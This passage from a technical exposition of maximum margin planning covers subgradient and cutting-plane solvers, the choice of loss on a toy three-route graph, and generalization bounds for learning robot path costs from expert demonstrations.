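With a regularizer, the objective curves upwards at least as fast as (λ/2)‖w‖² in every direction. Ratliff and colleagues use this to prove that a constant step α of at most 1/λ gives

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + αG²/λ,

where t is the number of updates and G is an upper limit on the length of the subgradients in the region around the minimum. The first term shrinks by the same factor in every round, which optimizers call linear convergence. The second term does not shrink, so the guarantee extends only to a region of radius G√(α/λ) around the optimum. A step one-tenth as large makes the radius about a third as large, but the first term then takes about ten times as many rounds to shrink by the same amount.

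On the three-route graph with λ = 0.5, which corresponds to C = 2, the optimum is (1.2, 1.4). A learner that starts there will leave it. The shortcut and the detour tie for the worst violation, and if the planner returns the detour, a step of 0.1 moves the weights to (1.34, 1.33). The subgradient is zero only for a mixture of 35% shortcut and 65% detour, which a single planner run cannot return. Over many rounds, however, the planner switches between the two. In the first 25 rounds from (1, 1.5), it returns the shortcut nine times and the detour 16 times, and the weights stay within 0.28 of the optimum. The theorem, with G = 3, guarantees only a radius of 1.34.

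To reach the optimum itself, the steps have to shrink. Ratliff and colleagues use steps of r/t in round t, with a positive constant r, and state that the weights then converge to the minimum, but more slowly than at a linear rate. The choice r = 1/λ has a simple interpretation for q = 1. If dₜ = Fμ* − Fμᵢ is the feature difference found in round t on a single map, the update becomes

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/t) wₜ + dₜ/(λt),

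so the weights are always the average of all the differences found so far, divided by λ. On the three-route graph, a shortcut share of p gives the weights (4 − 8p, 4p). The planner returns the shortcut whenever its share has fallen below 35% and the detour otherwise. Starting from zero, the weights jump to (4, 0) in the first round, reach the optimum exactly after 20 rounds and then move off it again. The swings keep getting smaller, and after t rounds the weights are within 6/t of the optimum.

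### Learning one map at a time

The same update works when maps arrive one after another. The robot plans a path with its current weights, then sees the path that the expert would have taken, and updates the weights with a step of 1/(λi) on map i. Ratliff and colleagues bound the total loss of the robot's plans over n maps. This is a regret bound, which compares the learner with the best fixed weights that it could have chosen in hindsight. If some weight vector w* meets every margin on every map, the 2006 theorem states that

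total loss ≤ (1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖w*‖².

Setting λ = √(1 + ln n) / (‖w*‖√n) then supposedly gives

total loss ≤ ‖w*‖ √(n(1 + ln n)).

This bound grows more slowly than n, so the average loss per map tends to zero. The 2007 theorem also covers the case where no weights are perfect, by adding the total hinge loss of w* to the right-hand side. To set λ this way, the designer must know n and the length of w* in advance.

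The second bound does not follow from the first. With the stated λ, each of the two terms in the first bound equals ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)), so their sum is twice the second bound. No other λ removes the difference, because the stated λ minimizes the sum. Both papers contain the same discrepancy. The likely cause is a missing factor of ½ in the first bound. The regularizer is (λ/2)‖w‖², so it contributes nλ‖w*‖²/2, and the standard analysis for subgradients of length at most 1 gives (1 + ln n)/(2λ) for the other term. With both factors of ½ included, the second bound is correct.

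The assumption about the features is more serious. The theorem requires the feature vector of each state to have a length of at most 1. But the standard analysis needs a limit G on the length of the subgradient, which contains the difference between the total features of two whole paths. On the three-route graph, an ordinary step has a feature vector of length 1, yet the detour's totals differ from the expert path's by 2 because it has two more steps. A detour with 100 extra steps would differ by 100. The bound, with λ adjusted to suit, becomes

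total loss ≤ G ‖w*‖ √(n(1 + ln n)).

Scaling down the features to make G equal to 1 doesn't help, because w* then has to be longer by the same factor. So the 2006 claim that the bound does not depend on the size of the policy holds only if the limit applies to features summed over a path.

The average loss still tends to zero as n grows. With w* = (2, 3) and G = 3, the average loss per map is at most about 2.6 over 100 maps and 0.35 over 10,000. If the maps are independent samples from the same source, averaging the weights over the run also gives a guarantee for new maps.

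### Methods that reuse earlier paths

Cutting-plane training keeps the paths, whereas the subgradient method discards each one after a single update. The algorithm of Tsochantaridis and colleagues starts with no constraints. For each example, it finds the output that most violates the margin and adds the corresponding constraint to a working set if the violation exceeds the current slack by more than a tolerance ε. It then solves the quadratic program over the working set and repeats these steps until no example adds a constraint.

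On the three-route graph with C = 4, this takes three planner runs:

1. At zero weights the detour has the worst violation. The shortest weight vector that satisfies its constraint is (2, 0).
2. At (2, 0) grass costs no more than bare ground, and the shortcut misses its margin by 6. Adding its constraint gives the weights (2, 3).
3. At (2, 3) every path meets its margin, and training stops.

Tsochantaridis and colleagues prove that, with margin rescaling and a penalty proportional to the slack, the method adds at most

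max {2nΔ/ε, 8CΔR²/ε²}

constraints, where Δ is the largest loss and R is the greatest length of any feature difference. The number of possible outputs does not appear in the bound, so it holds even when a map has billions of routes. It is very loose, however. For the three-route graph with ε = 0.1, it allows 102,400 constraints, while the run above needs two.

The working set typically grows with the number of examples, so the quadratic programs become slow on large data sets. In *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, Joachims, Finley and Yu replaced the separate slacks with a single slack for the whole data set. Each round combines the worst outputs of all the examples into one constraint. The number of rounds is then at most about 16R²C/ε, regardless of the number of examples. In their experiments, the working set usually stayed below a few hundred constraints, even with hundreds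 of thousands of examples. For planning, each round still requires running the planner on every map, but with 30 features the quadratic program between rounds would be small. Linear constraints that keep the costs positive can be added to it directly.

*Structured Prediction, Dual Extragradient and Bregman Projections* (Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan, 2006) instead treats training as a game in which the weights are chosen to minimize the objective and the outputs to maximize it. Updating both by following their gradients usually makes them oscillate, which the extragradient method prevents by taking trial steps. The number of steps grows in proportion to 1/ε. The method needs memory for about four times the number of weights, plus storage for a single example.

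This method works only if the search for the worst output is a linear program, and it has to project fractional outputs back onto the allowed set. For matching words between two languages, the projection is a flow problem with quadratic costs. On a grid map, it would be a similar flow problem involving every move, which A* cannot solve. Ratliff and colleagues say the advantage of the subgradient method is that it works with any fast planner. They left a direct comparison of the methods to later work.

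The subgradient method has its own practical drawbacks. According to Lacoste-Julien, Jaggi and colleagues (2012), in *Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs*, practitioners find it frustrating because the results depend heavily on the step sizes and it is hard to decide when to stop. Their solution applies the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method from 1956, to the dual problem. For a single map and q = 1, each round has three parts:

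1. The planner finds the path with the worst violation, and its feature difference divided by λ gives a target weight vector.
2. A formula gives the fraction γ of the distance to the target that improves the dual objective the most.
3. The weights move that fraction of the way to the target.

This step is the same as a subgradient step of size γ/λ, but the dual objective is a smooth quadratic function, so choosing the best step cannot leave the learner stuck at a kink. On the three-route graph with λ = 0.5, the first planner run from zero weights returns the detour and gives the target (4, 0). The formula gives γ = 0.5, so the weights move to (2, 0), whereas the subgradient method with steps of 1/(λt) moves them to (4, 0).

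The same calculation gives the duality gap, an upper limit on how far the current objective is above its minimum. At (2, 0), the objective is 7 and the gap is 6, so the minimum must be at least 1, and it is in fact 2.45. The learner can stop when the gap is small enough. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues also show that the single-slack cutting-plane method is a variant of Frank–Wolfe that, in every round, recalculates the best mixture of all the paths found so far.

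Their block-coordinate version updates one randomly chosen example at a time, so each step needs only one planner run. It keeps a convergence rate of order 1/ε even if the search for the worst output is approximate, and it outperformed the other solvers in their experiments. *A Multi-Plane Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Training Structural SVMs* (2014) adapts it to problems where each search takes a lot of computation, as planning on a large map can. These solvers suit maximum margin planning with q = 1, but their standard formulation places no constraints on the weights. A designer who needs positive costs would have to add constraints to the problem, whereas the subgradient method needs only a projection after each step.

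### The 2007 tests

Ratliff and colleagues tested the subgradient method on two tasks that other researchers had solved with quadratic programs. For handwritten word recognition, they kept the plain pixel features and ten folds from the 2003 work, and updated the weights after each word. The average prediction error was 0.20, statistically equivalent to the 2003 result, and all ten folds took 17 seconds in total. When they reversed the split and trained on 5,500 words instead of 600, the error fell to 0.13. A fast solver can therefore improve accuracy by making it practical to train on more data.

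The convergence theorem does not explain this speed. The learner used steps of 1/(2√t), which are neither constant nor proportional to 1/t. The regularization constant was also only 1/120,000 for 600 words. With a constant step of 0.5, the first term in the bound would take about 166,000 updates to halve. With steps of 1/(λt), the first update would be 120,000 times the subgradient. The theorem shows that the method is sound, but the learner evidently reached useful weights long before the guarantee took effect.

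The second task was to label points in a laser scan as ground, shrubs, trees or buildings. A height threshold identified the ground, and the model had to distinguish the other three classes using 90 features per point. Earlier work had trained this model with CPLEX, a commercial solver, whose memory requirements limited the training set to about 30,000 of the 20 million points. The subgradient method reached a lower objective than CPLEX after 1,950 rounds, or about 65 minutes, the same as the reported training time for CPLEX. A Newton variant, which takes shorter steps in directions where past subgradients have been large, beat CPLEX's objective within 550 rounds, or about 15 minutes. Both versions of the method took about two seconds per round and spent most of that time searching for the worst labelling.

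This comparison favours the subgradient methods, but by an uncertain amount. Part of the difference between the objectives may come from how the hinge loss was computed. CPLEX solved a relaxed problem that allows fractional labels, which can overstate the loss, while the subgradient methods used an approximate search, which can miss the worst labelling and understate the loss. The subgradient methods' advantage in memory is clearer, because their memory use grows only linearly with the number of training points.

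### Learning from approximate planners

The approximate search in the laser test also raises a theoretical question, reflected in the title under which the 2007 paper appeared in the conference proceedings, *(Approximate) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (2007). If the search misses the worst violation, the feature difference it produces may not be a true subgradient. Ratliff and colleagues define a γ-subgradient of a function h as a vector g with

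h(w′) ≥ h(w) + g · (w′ − w) − γh(w) for every w′.

They prove that if the learner follows γ-subgradients of its objective, its long-run average loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average hinge loss of the best weights. With γ = 0.1, the bound is about 11% higher than with exact subgradients. They also prove that if the search always finds an output whose score (higher is better) is at least a fraction η of the maximum, it gives a (1 − η)-subgradient of the maximum score.

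Ratliff and colleagues point out that the two results do not fit together. An approximate search gives an error proportional to the best score, but the regret bound requires one proportional to the training objective. This matters because the hinge loss is the difference between two scores and can be close to zero when both are large.

The three-route graph shows how large the gap can be. With weights of (1, 1.5), the hinge loss is 2. Suppose the planner returns the shortcut, whose loss-augmented cost of 5 is 25% above the minimum. The shortcut violates its margin by only 1, which is half of the hinge loss, so the regret bound requires γ = 0.5 and allows twice the loss. The update moves the weights to (0.8, 1.7), which raises the hinge loss to 2.4. If the planner instead returns the expert path, the measured violation is 0, so γ is 1 and the bound is infinite.

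A weaker guarantee does hold. Let δ be the difference between the true hinge loss and the violation that the planner found. The path it returned still satisfies

h(w′) ≥ h(w) − δ + (Fμᵢ − Fμ*) · (w′ − w) for every w′,

and carrying δ through the regret analysis adds the average δ to the bound on the learner's average hinge loss. A planner that occasionally misses a small violation therefore does little harm. But if a planner's error is a fixed percentage of the route's cost, δ may stay large however long training continues.

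## How the choice of loss changes the learned reward

All of these solvers minimize the same objective, but the learned reward depends heavily on the loss the designer chooses. The loss sets how much the demonstration's reward must exceed that of each alternative, and training looks for the shortest weight vector that provides those margins. Training on the same demonstrations with different losses can therefore produce robots that drive differently.

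### Five losses on the same three routes

On the three-route graph, let L₁ be the loss of the shortcut and L₂ the loss of the detour. If C is large enough for the slack to vanish, the margins require

w₁ ≥ L₂/2 and w₂ ≥ w₁ + L₁/2.

In the shortest vector that satisfies both conditions, each weight is as small as the conditions allow, so w₁ = L₂/2 and w₂ = (L₁ + L₂)/2. The table below applies these formulas to five losses. The smoothed loss is 1 for each grass cell but 0.25 for each of the detour's cells b1 to b4, on the assumption that they lie right beside the expert's road. The last two columns apply the weights to a new map, where the robot can reach the goal in 4 steps over three grass cells or in 9 steps by road.

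| Loss | L₁ | L₂ | Cost weights | w₂/w₁ | Grass route | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited cells off the expert path | 2 | 4 | (2, 3) | 1.5 | 17 | 18 |
| Expert cells missed | 4 | 2 | (1, 3) | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Both counts added together | 6 | 6 | (3, 6) | 2 | 30 | 27 |
| 0-1 loss | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Smoothed loss | 2 | 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

All five weight vectors reproduce the demonstration. On the new map, only the loss that counts visited cells sends the robot across the grass.

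In every row, the shortcut costs exactly L₁ more than the expert path and the detour exactly L₂ more. The ratio that determines the robot's plans is

w₂/w₁ = 1 + L₁/L₂.

The demonstration shows only that this ratio is above 1. The designer supplies the rest.

With more maps, the loss also determines which margins bind, meaning which ones the solution meets exactly. In the second map from the first section, the expert crosses one grass cell on a 4-step route instead of taking a 14-step detour on bare ground. If the two routes share no cells between start and goal, the detour has 13 cells off the expert path, and its margin requires 10w₁ − w₂ ≥ 13. The weights (2, 3) already give a gap of 17, so under the visited-cell loss the second demonstration does not change the solution.

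Under the smoothed loss, the weights (0.5, 1.5) give a gap of only 3.5, well short of the long detour's loss, which is still 13 because the detour is far from the expert path. Training has to raise the weights to about (1.56, 2.56), where the margin of the first map's detour no longer binds. The ratio of the weights drops from 3 to 1.64, and on the new map the grass route costs 13.9 and the road 14. The second demonstration was compatible with any ratio below 10, including 3, so the plan changed because of the margin that the loss attached to the long detour.

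This dependence comes from margin rescaling. Slack rescaling requires a margin of 1 for every alternative, so all five losses would give (0.5, 1) on the three-route graph. With slack rescaling, the loss affects the weights only if some slack remains.

### Why paths split the Hamming loss

The rows for visited cells and missed cells are both versions of the Hamming loss. When a program reads words, the two versions are the same number, because every wrong letter takes the place of a correct one. Paths can differ in length. If a path has more steps than the expert path, it visits more wrong cells than it misses right ones:

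(visited cells off the expert path) − (expert cells missed) = (steps of the path) − (steps of the expert path).

The difference is 4 − 2 = 8 − 6 for the detour and 2 − 4 = 4 − 6 for the shortcut. Counting visited cells instead of missed cells therefore adds one unit of loss for every extra step.

Such a charge goes straight into the learned costs. Suppose two losses differ by a weighted sum of the features, so that for some vector a and every path

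L′(μ) = L(μ) + a · (Fμ − Fμᵢ).

The structured hinge loss is the largest value of L(μ) − w · (Fμ − Fμᵢ) over all paths. Substituting L′ for L gives

h′(w) = h(w − a).

The new loss requires the same margins as the old one, but with the vector a added to the weights. Switching from the missed-cell loss to the visited-cell loss gives a = (1, 0), so the solution moves from (1, 3) to (2, 3). The robot becomes more willing to cross grass because the new loss raises the weight on every step without changing the extra weight on grass. If C is too small to remove the slack, the penalty on large weights keeps the solution from shifting by exactly a. With C = 1, for instance, the missed-cell loss gives (0, 1) and the visited-cell loss gives (0.8, 0.6).

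Like paths, segmentations of text can vary in their number of parts. Sarawagi and Gupta describe a loss for dividing text into labelled segments, such as the author and title of a citation, with one penalty for predicting a segment that is not there and another for missing a real one. A designer can also penalise the two kinds of error separately for paths. On the three-route graph, suppose the penalty is 1 for each wrongly visited cell and k for each missed expert cell. The ratio of the weights is then 1 + (1 + 2k)/(2 + k), which rises from 1.5 at k = 0 towards 3 as k grows. The plan on the new map changes from grass to road at k = 0.25. The choice of k should reflect whether entering ground the expert avoided matters more in use than missing places the expert chose.

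### Decisions, states and known hazards

For maps where moves can fail, Ratliff and colleagues suggest a loss that penalizes either states the expert chose not to enter or actions that differ from the expert's.

In the frozen pond example from the quadratic-program section, half of the crossings took 2 steps, and the other half slid off course and took 10. Suppose the loss adds 1 for each cell outside the short crossing, and a slide passes through nine such cells. The expert's own policy then has an expected loss of 4.5. The hinge loss can't fall below that for any choice of weights, because the expert's policy is itself one of the alternatives. A loss on actions would instead be zero for both kinds of crossing, because sliding is not a decision.

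A loss on actions adds 1 each time the robot leaves the expert path and nothing while it stays off the path. On the three-route graph, each alternative leaves the path once, so this loss equals the 0-1 loss and gives (0.5, 1). On a longer map, a robot that leaves the path at the first junction and never returns has a loss of 1, while a robot that steps around five puddles and rejoins the path each time has a loss of 5. This loss is reasonable for counting bad decisions but is a poor measure of danger that depends on where the robot spends its time.

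The loss can also encode knowledge that is missing from the demonstrations. Ratliff and colleagues propose marking certain state-action pairs as poor choices, which forces a large margin against paths that use them. Suppose a designer knows that grass hides ditches, and so raises the loss of each grass cell from 1 to 3. The shortcut's loss becomes 6, and the weights change from (2, 3) to (2, 5). This is the shift described above with a = (0, 2), since the expert path has no grass. On the new map, the grass route now has a total cost of 23, compared with 18 for the road, so the robot stays on the road.

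Marks of this kind should not apply to cells on the expert path. Otherwise the expert path has a positive loss, and some slack remains however good the weights are. A mark has no effect if every path through the marked cells already exceeds its required margin.

### Smoothing the loss around the expert path

A person who draws a route along a wide road does not require the robot to follow that line exactly. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues reported "somewhat better performance" after smoothing the loss so that nearby paths were also acceptable, but gave no figures. In the same year, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, typically used a plain count of the visited cells that were off the expert path. By 2009, in *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues described the smoothed loss as their usual choice and recommended it for noisy demonstrations.

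Adding a second lane to the road on the three-route graph gives a stronger argument for smoothing than these reports provide. The robot can then leave e1, drive through three lane cells in place of e2, e3 and e4, and rejoin at e5. This path also has 6 steps and no grass, so it costs the same as the expert path under any weights. With a loss of 1 per cell, its margin is 3 and its gap is always 0, so the slack can never fall below 3.

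All alternatives on a map share one slack, so this slack also excuses the other routes. The shortcut and the detour now only have to satisfy

w₂ ≥ w₁ − 0.5 and w₁ ≥ 0.5.

The minimum-norm solution is (0.5, 0), which gives grass no extra cost. The expert path costs 3 and the shortcut costs 2, so the robot drives through the grass. A larger C does not help. If the lane cells and the detour's cells have a loss of 0.25 each, the unavoidable slack drops to 0.75 and the weights become (0.125, 0.75). The expert path then costs 0.75, the shortcut 2, and the detour 1. The lane still costs the same as the expert path, which does no harm.

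The loss should therefore be small when the features do not distinguish an alternative from the demonstration. Ratliff and colleagues apply this idea to a three-fingered robot hand. Different settings of the hand can produce nearly the same grasp, because one finger can take another's place. Their loss measures the distances between fingertips under the best pairing of the fingers, so such swaps do not change it. They note that grasps with a low loss then tend to have similar features and costs.

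For a walking robot, Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa, in *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*, used a loss that depends on the distance d between a candidate foothold and the one the operator chose:

L = 1 − exp(−d²/(2σ²)).

The loss is 0.39 at a distance of σ from the expert's path, 0.86 at 2σ and 0.99 at 3σ. The designer sets σ, which determines how large a region counts as nearly correct. If σ is too large, that region may include a ditch beside the expert's road, and training then requires hardly any margin between the expert's path and one through the ditch.

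Sarawagi and Gupta's method, PosLearn, avoids shared slack by giving each position where an error can occur its own slack and a margin of 1. In their tests it reduced errors by up to 25% compared with margin rescaling. On a map, the positions would be the cells off the expert path, and every path through such a cell would have to cost at least 1 more than the expert path. The lane cells would keep their slack, but the grass cells would still require 2w₂ − 2w₁ ≥ 1 and the detour's cells 2w₁ ≥ 1. The resulting weights are (0.5, 1), which keep the robot on the road even without smoothing. Using ordinary costs, one search forward from the start and one backward from the goal would find the lowest-cost path through each cell.

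### When the expert path is longer than it needs to be

Smoothing does not fix every imprecise demonstration. Suppose the expert drives 12 steps over uniform ground where 10 would do, and each step costs w₁. The shorter path misses its margin by 2w₁ plus its loss. Smoothing reduces the loss, but the 2w₁ term remains and pushes the step cost towards zero. According to *Learning to Search*, people often draw paths a few percent longer than necessary. Such examples can lower the learned cost of grass or other rough ground enough to spoil what the learner gets from better examples.

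One of the two remedies Ratliff and colleagues offer is to replace the expert path with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around it. In the example, if the 10-step path lies within the corridor, it becomes the target and the conflict disappears. The corridor can also consist of all paths whose loss is below some threshold, so the loss helps determine what counts as the demonstration. Using a corridor makes the objective non-convex, but they found the results satisfactory with more than a few examples. In their navigation tests, the corridor reduced the loss on validation paths as long as it was not too wide.

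Their other remedy changes the update by dividing each path's feature counts by their overall size before subtracting one path's counts from the other's. If this size is the number of steps, the feature difference in the example changes from 12 − 10 to 12/12 − 10/10 = 0, so the step cost does not change. In the same tests, this normalization also reduced the validation loss.

Normalization also discards information. On the three-route graph, the expert path and the detour both have per-step features of (1, 0), so a learner can no longer learn from the detour that extra steps are bad. Suppose a linear learner starts from the weights (1, 0) and uses normalized updates with no penalty on large weights. The step cost stays at 1 and only the grass cost, w₂, can change. With the visited-cell loss, w₂ rises to about 1, where the loss-augmented planner switches from the shortcut to the detour. The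 detour's normalized update is zero, so training stalls with the expert path and the shortcut almost tied at a cost of 6. With the smoothed loss, the detour already has its full margin, and w₂ rises to 2. Normalized updates therefore depend on a loss that does not require large margins against harmless extra length.

The length weights βᵢ in the 2006 objective only affect how training balances slack between maps. If every path can have its full margin, the weights don't affect the learned costs.

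Dividing the loss by length changes the margins. Dividing by the length of the expert path leaves the ratio L₁/L₂ unchanged on a single map, but it lowers the margins on maps with long expert paths relative to maps with short ones. If the visited-cell loss is instead divided by the length of the planned path, the shortcut's loss becomes 2/4 and the detour's becomes 4/8. With both losses equal to 0.5, the learned weights are (0.25, 0.5), and the robot takes the road on the new map.

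For overhead navigation, *Learning to Search* defines the loss as an average over the cells of the planned path. An average is not decomposable, because each cell's share depends on the length of the whole path. The paper's training algorithm subtracts a fixed amount for each cell, so the average is probably used only to compare finished plans.

### The scale of the loss

Multiplying every loss by the same factor leaves L₁/L₂ unchanged, and if the slack is zero, the plans don't change either. When the slack is nonzero, the result also depends on C. The table shows solutions for the three-route graph with the slack penalized in proportion to its size (q = 1).

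| Loss (shortcut, detour) | C | Cost weights | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (0.6, 0.7) | expert path |
| (2, 4) | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | shortcut |
| (4, 8) | 1 | (1.2, 0.4) | shortcut |
| (4, 8) | 2 | (1.6, 1.2) | shortcut |

With C fixed at 1, halving the loss is enough to correct the plan. Larger losses require larger gaps, but at this C the penalty on large weights means that a smaller share of the required gap is met as the loss grows. In the last row, the loss and C are both twice their values in the second row, and the weights also double.

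The earlier substitution w = su implies that, for any factor s, multiplying both the loss and C by s multiplies the weights by s and leaves every plan the same. With a squared slack penalty (q = 2), multiplying the loss alone by s has the same effect.

Tsochantaridis and colleagues stated in 2005 that margin rescaling, unlike slack rescaling, is not invariant to the scale of the loss. This is consistent with the rule above, because their statement is about whether the weight vector itself stays the same. Under slack rescaling, the weights stay the same if the designer multiplies the loss by s and divides C by s. Under margin rescaling, changing C is not enough in general. With a loss of (4, 8), for example, no value of C gives the weights (2, 3). Tsochantaridis and colleagues note that the features need rescaling as well. If the designer multiplies both the features and the loss by s and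 divides C by s, the weights stay the same and every cost is s times as large. This produces the same cost map as the rule above. A planner that only compares totals gives the same routes in either case.

A designer who changes the loss but keeps the old C also changes the effective strength of the regularization. On the three-route graph, the slack vanishes at C = 1.25 for the 0-1 loss, at 4 for visited cells and at 7.5 for both counts together. A comparison of these losses at one fixed C would mostly reflect their difference in size. The designer should choose C separately for each loss, using held-out paths.

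The units of the features matter for the same reason. Ratliff and colleagues point out that a feature with ten times the range of another tends to dominate, since a small weight on it changes the cost as much as a large weight on the other. Suppose the designer records each grass cell as 10 instead of 1, with the loss at (2, 4) and C at 1. The extra cost of a grass cell rises from 0.6 to about 2.9, and the step cost rises from 0.8 to 1.9. The robot now takes the expert path, although neither the demonstration nor the loss has changed.

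Anything that fixes the size of the costs also interferes with rescaling. A designer who penalizes distance from a prior guess w₀ has to multiply w₀ by s too, and the same applies to any minimum cost per cell. A constraint that compares two costs, such as grass costing at least three times as much as road, needs no adjustment.

The scale of the loss became a practical problem for the walking robot, whose candidate footholds formed a grid of 31 by 31 cells. With σ set to three cells, the loss in the formula above never exceeds 1, but a loss of d²/(2σ²) reaches 25 from the centre to a corner. *Learning to Search* reports that the earlier version of the learner needed a loss between 0 and 1 to generalize. The version that adjusts the logarithm of the cost also worked with the squared distance. If the expert's foothold costs 1, a foothold that must cost 26 needs a log-cost of only 3.3, so large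 gaps are easier to produce. Ratliff and colleagues note that taking the exponential never changes which option is best in a choice among single footholds. However, it changes the effect of the margin and therefore what the learner learns.

Choi and Stratos object to large losses in general because, with margin rescaling, the training loss can stay high even when every prediction is correct, which leads to updates they consider wasteful. Whether the objection holds for a planner depends on what the extra margin achieves. On the three-route graph, such updates turn a slight preference for the expert path into a clear one. But once the route is correct on every map, further updates also bring the cost gaps closer to the designer's loss, whether or not those gaps reflect anything about the expert.

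### Reading the learned costs as preferences

Maximum margin planning does not assume that a true reward exists, and a learned cost map does not necessarily describe what the expert cares about. On the three-route graph, the learner returns the same weights whether the expert considers grass twice or a hundred times as bad as an ordinary step, so the weights cannot be read as a measure of how much the expert dislikes grass.

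Demonstrations can narrow this freedom, but they have to limit the ratio from both sides. Suppose the expert takes the 9-step road on the new map, which shows that w₂/w₁ is above 5/3. On another map, the expert crosses one grass cell on a 4-step route instead of taking a 6-step road, which shows that the ratio is below 2. The table gives the learned ratio for each loss without slack. On both added maps, the routes share no cells between the start and the goal, and the smoothed loss applies in full because the routes are far apart.

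| Loss | Three-route graph alone | With the 9-step road | With both added maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited cells off the expert path | 1.5 | 2.17 | 1.72 |
| Expert cells missed | 3 | 4.33 | 1.82 |
| Both counts added together | 2 | 2.89 | 1.77 |
| 0-1 loss | 2 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| Smoothed loss | 3 | 3.67 | 1.72 |

The road demonstration alone corrects the plan under the visited-cell loss, but it spreads the five ratios further apart. Like the original demonstration, it shows only that grass is bad. The map where the expert accepts some grass brings the ratios to within 0.1 of each other. The learned ratio then depends mostly on the expert, and the loss affects plans only on maps where two routes are nearly tied.

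Such precise demonstrations need a high penalty on slack. The expert's choices on the two added maps were only slightly better than the alternatives, so only large weights can give them full margins. With the visited-cell loss, the weights become (18, 31), about ten times as large as (2, 3), and C/n has to be at least 209 for the slack to vanish. If C/n is 4, which was enough for the three-route graph alone, the weights are only (2, 4.33). The robot then fails to reproduce the most informative demonstration, taking the 6-step road at a cost of 12 instead of the expert's route across the grass at 12.33.

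A fixed constraint can achieve part of the same effect without large weights. On the three-route graph, the constraint from the projection example, w₂ ≥ 2w₁, changes the solution for the visited-cells loss from (2, 3) to (2, 4) and leaves the other four solutions unchanged. The weights learned under all five losses now lead the robot along the road on the new map. The ratio of the weights still depends more on the designer than on the expert, but the part set by the constraint is now an explicit assumption that an engineer can check or dispute.

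## What a small training objective guarantees about the planned paths

The learner cannot directly minimize any loss the designer chooses, because the loss of the planned path jumps when the planner switches to a different path and stays constant otherwise, which leaves no useful gradient. The learner minimizes the structured hinge loss instead, but a small hinge loss is useful only if it implies something about the paths the robot will drive.

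### The hinge is never smaller than the loss

Let μ̂ be the visitation counts of the path that the ordinary planner returns for weights w. This path is one of the alternatives in the hinge's minimum, so the minimum is at most w · Fμ̂ − L(μ̂), and

h(w) ≥ w · Fμᵢ − w · Fμ̂ + L(μ̂).

The planner returns a cheapest path, so w · Fμ̂ is at most w · Fμᵢ. The first two terms therefore add up to at least zero, which leaves

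h(w) ≥ L(μ̂).

Tsochantaridis and colleagues prove the same result for structured outputs in general: the average slack on the training set is at least the average loss. The proof works for any loss, decomposable or not, and assumes nothing about where the maps come from. But the planner must be able to reproduce the demonstrated path, because otherwise the hinge can be negative, as it was for the lucky crossing of the frozen pond. The planner must also be exact. If all costs are positive and the planner may return a path that costs up to *a* times the minimum, the bound weakens to L(μ̂) ≤ h(w) + (*a* − 1) w · Fμᵢ.

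With the squared, per-step penalty of the 2006 experiments, the objective limits the average squared loss per step instead. An average squared loss of 0.01 means the average loss per step is at most 0.1. When Tsochantaridis and colleagues square the slack, they use the square root of the loss as the margin, so the squared slack bounds the loss itself.

The bound can be very loose, as the three-route graph shows.

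| Weights | Hinge loss | Planned route | Loss of the planned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6) | 3 | expert path | 0 |
| (1, 1.5) | 2 | expert path | 0 |
| (1.2, 1.1) | 2.2 | shortcut | 2 |
| (1, 0.5) | 3 | shortcut | 2 |
| (10, 5) | 12 | shortcut | 2 |

At (1, 1.5) the hinge is 2 because the detour falls 2 short of its margin, but the planner still takes the expert path. At (10, 5) the hinge is large because the shortcut costs 10 less than the expert path, and the hinge includes this full difference. Moving from (0.5, 0.6) to (1.2, 1.1) lowers the hinge from 3 to 2.2 but turns a correct plan into a wrong one.

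Only a hinge below 2 guarantees the expert path on this graph, because every wrong path has a loss of at least 2. Similarly, if every wrong path on every map has a loss of at least 2 and the average hinge is 0.1, the planner gets at most 5% of the maps wrong.

### From training maps to new ones

So far this covers only maps for which the designer has an expert path. For new examples, Taskar and colleagues proved a generalization bound in 2003. Their outputs have m labels with k possible values each, and the loss is the fraction of wrong labels. Suppose that the feature vector of every edge has length at most R and that no label has more than d edges. Then there is a constant K such that, for n independent training examples and any margin γ > 0, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

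expected loss ≤ margin loss on the training set + √( (K/n) [ (R²‖w‖²d²/γ²) (ln n + ln m + ln d + ln k) + ln(1/δ) ] ).

The margin loss is a pessimistic version of the training loss. It is the largest loss that can result when the cost of each output may change by up to γ times its number of wrong labels. For routes, the allowed change is γ times the route's loss. At (1, 1.5), each wrong route costs more than the expert path by exactly half its loss. If γ is below 0.5, no allowed change makes a wrong route the cheapest, so the margin loss is 0. If γ is above 0.5, the detour can become the cheapest, and its full loss of 4 counts. A larger γ therefore raises the first term of the bound, but it also shrinks the second.

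The number of labels appears only inside a logarithm. For 600 words of eight letters, the four logarithms add up to about 12.4. With 800-letter words, the sum would be 17.0 and the square root would grow by at most 17%. According to Taskar and colleagues, an earlier bound by Collins grew linearly with the number of labels. They improve on it by approximating the possible loss functions with a finite collection, built edge by edge so that its size grows only polynomially with the number of edges. They give no value for K, so the bound describes how the error scales but gives no figure for a particular training run.

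In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues removed even the logarithm. Their bound is for a learner that goes through T independent maps, updates its weights after each one and finally returns the average w̄ of the weights it used. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss of w̄ on a new map ≤ (1/T) Σ hₜ(wₜ) + √( (2/T) ln(1/δ) ),

where hₜ(wₜ) is the hinge on map t just before the learner updates on it. The argument has four steps:

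1. The weights wₜ depend only on earlier maps, so map t serves as a fresh test. Its hinge is an unbiased estimate of the expected hinge at wₜ.
2. Over many maps the errors of these estimates largely cancel. The square root limits what remains.
3. The hinge is convex, so its expected value at the average weights is at most the average of its expected values at the individual weights.
4. The loss is at most the hinge.

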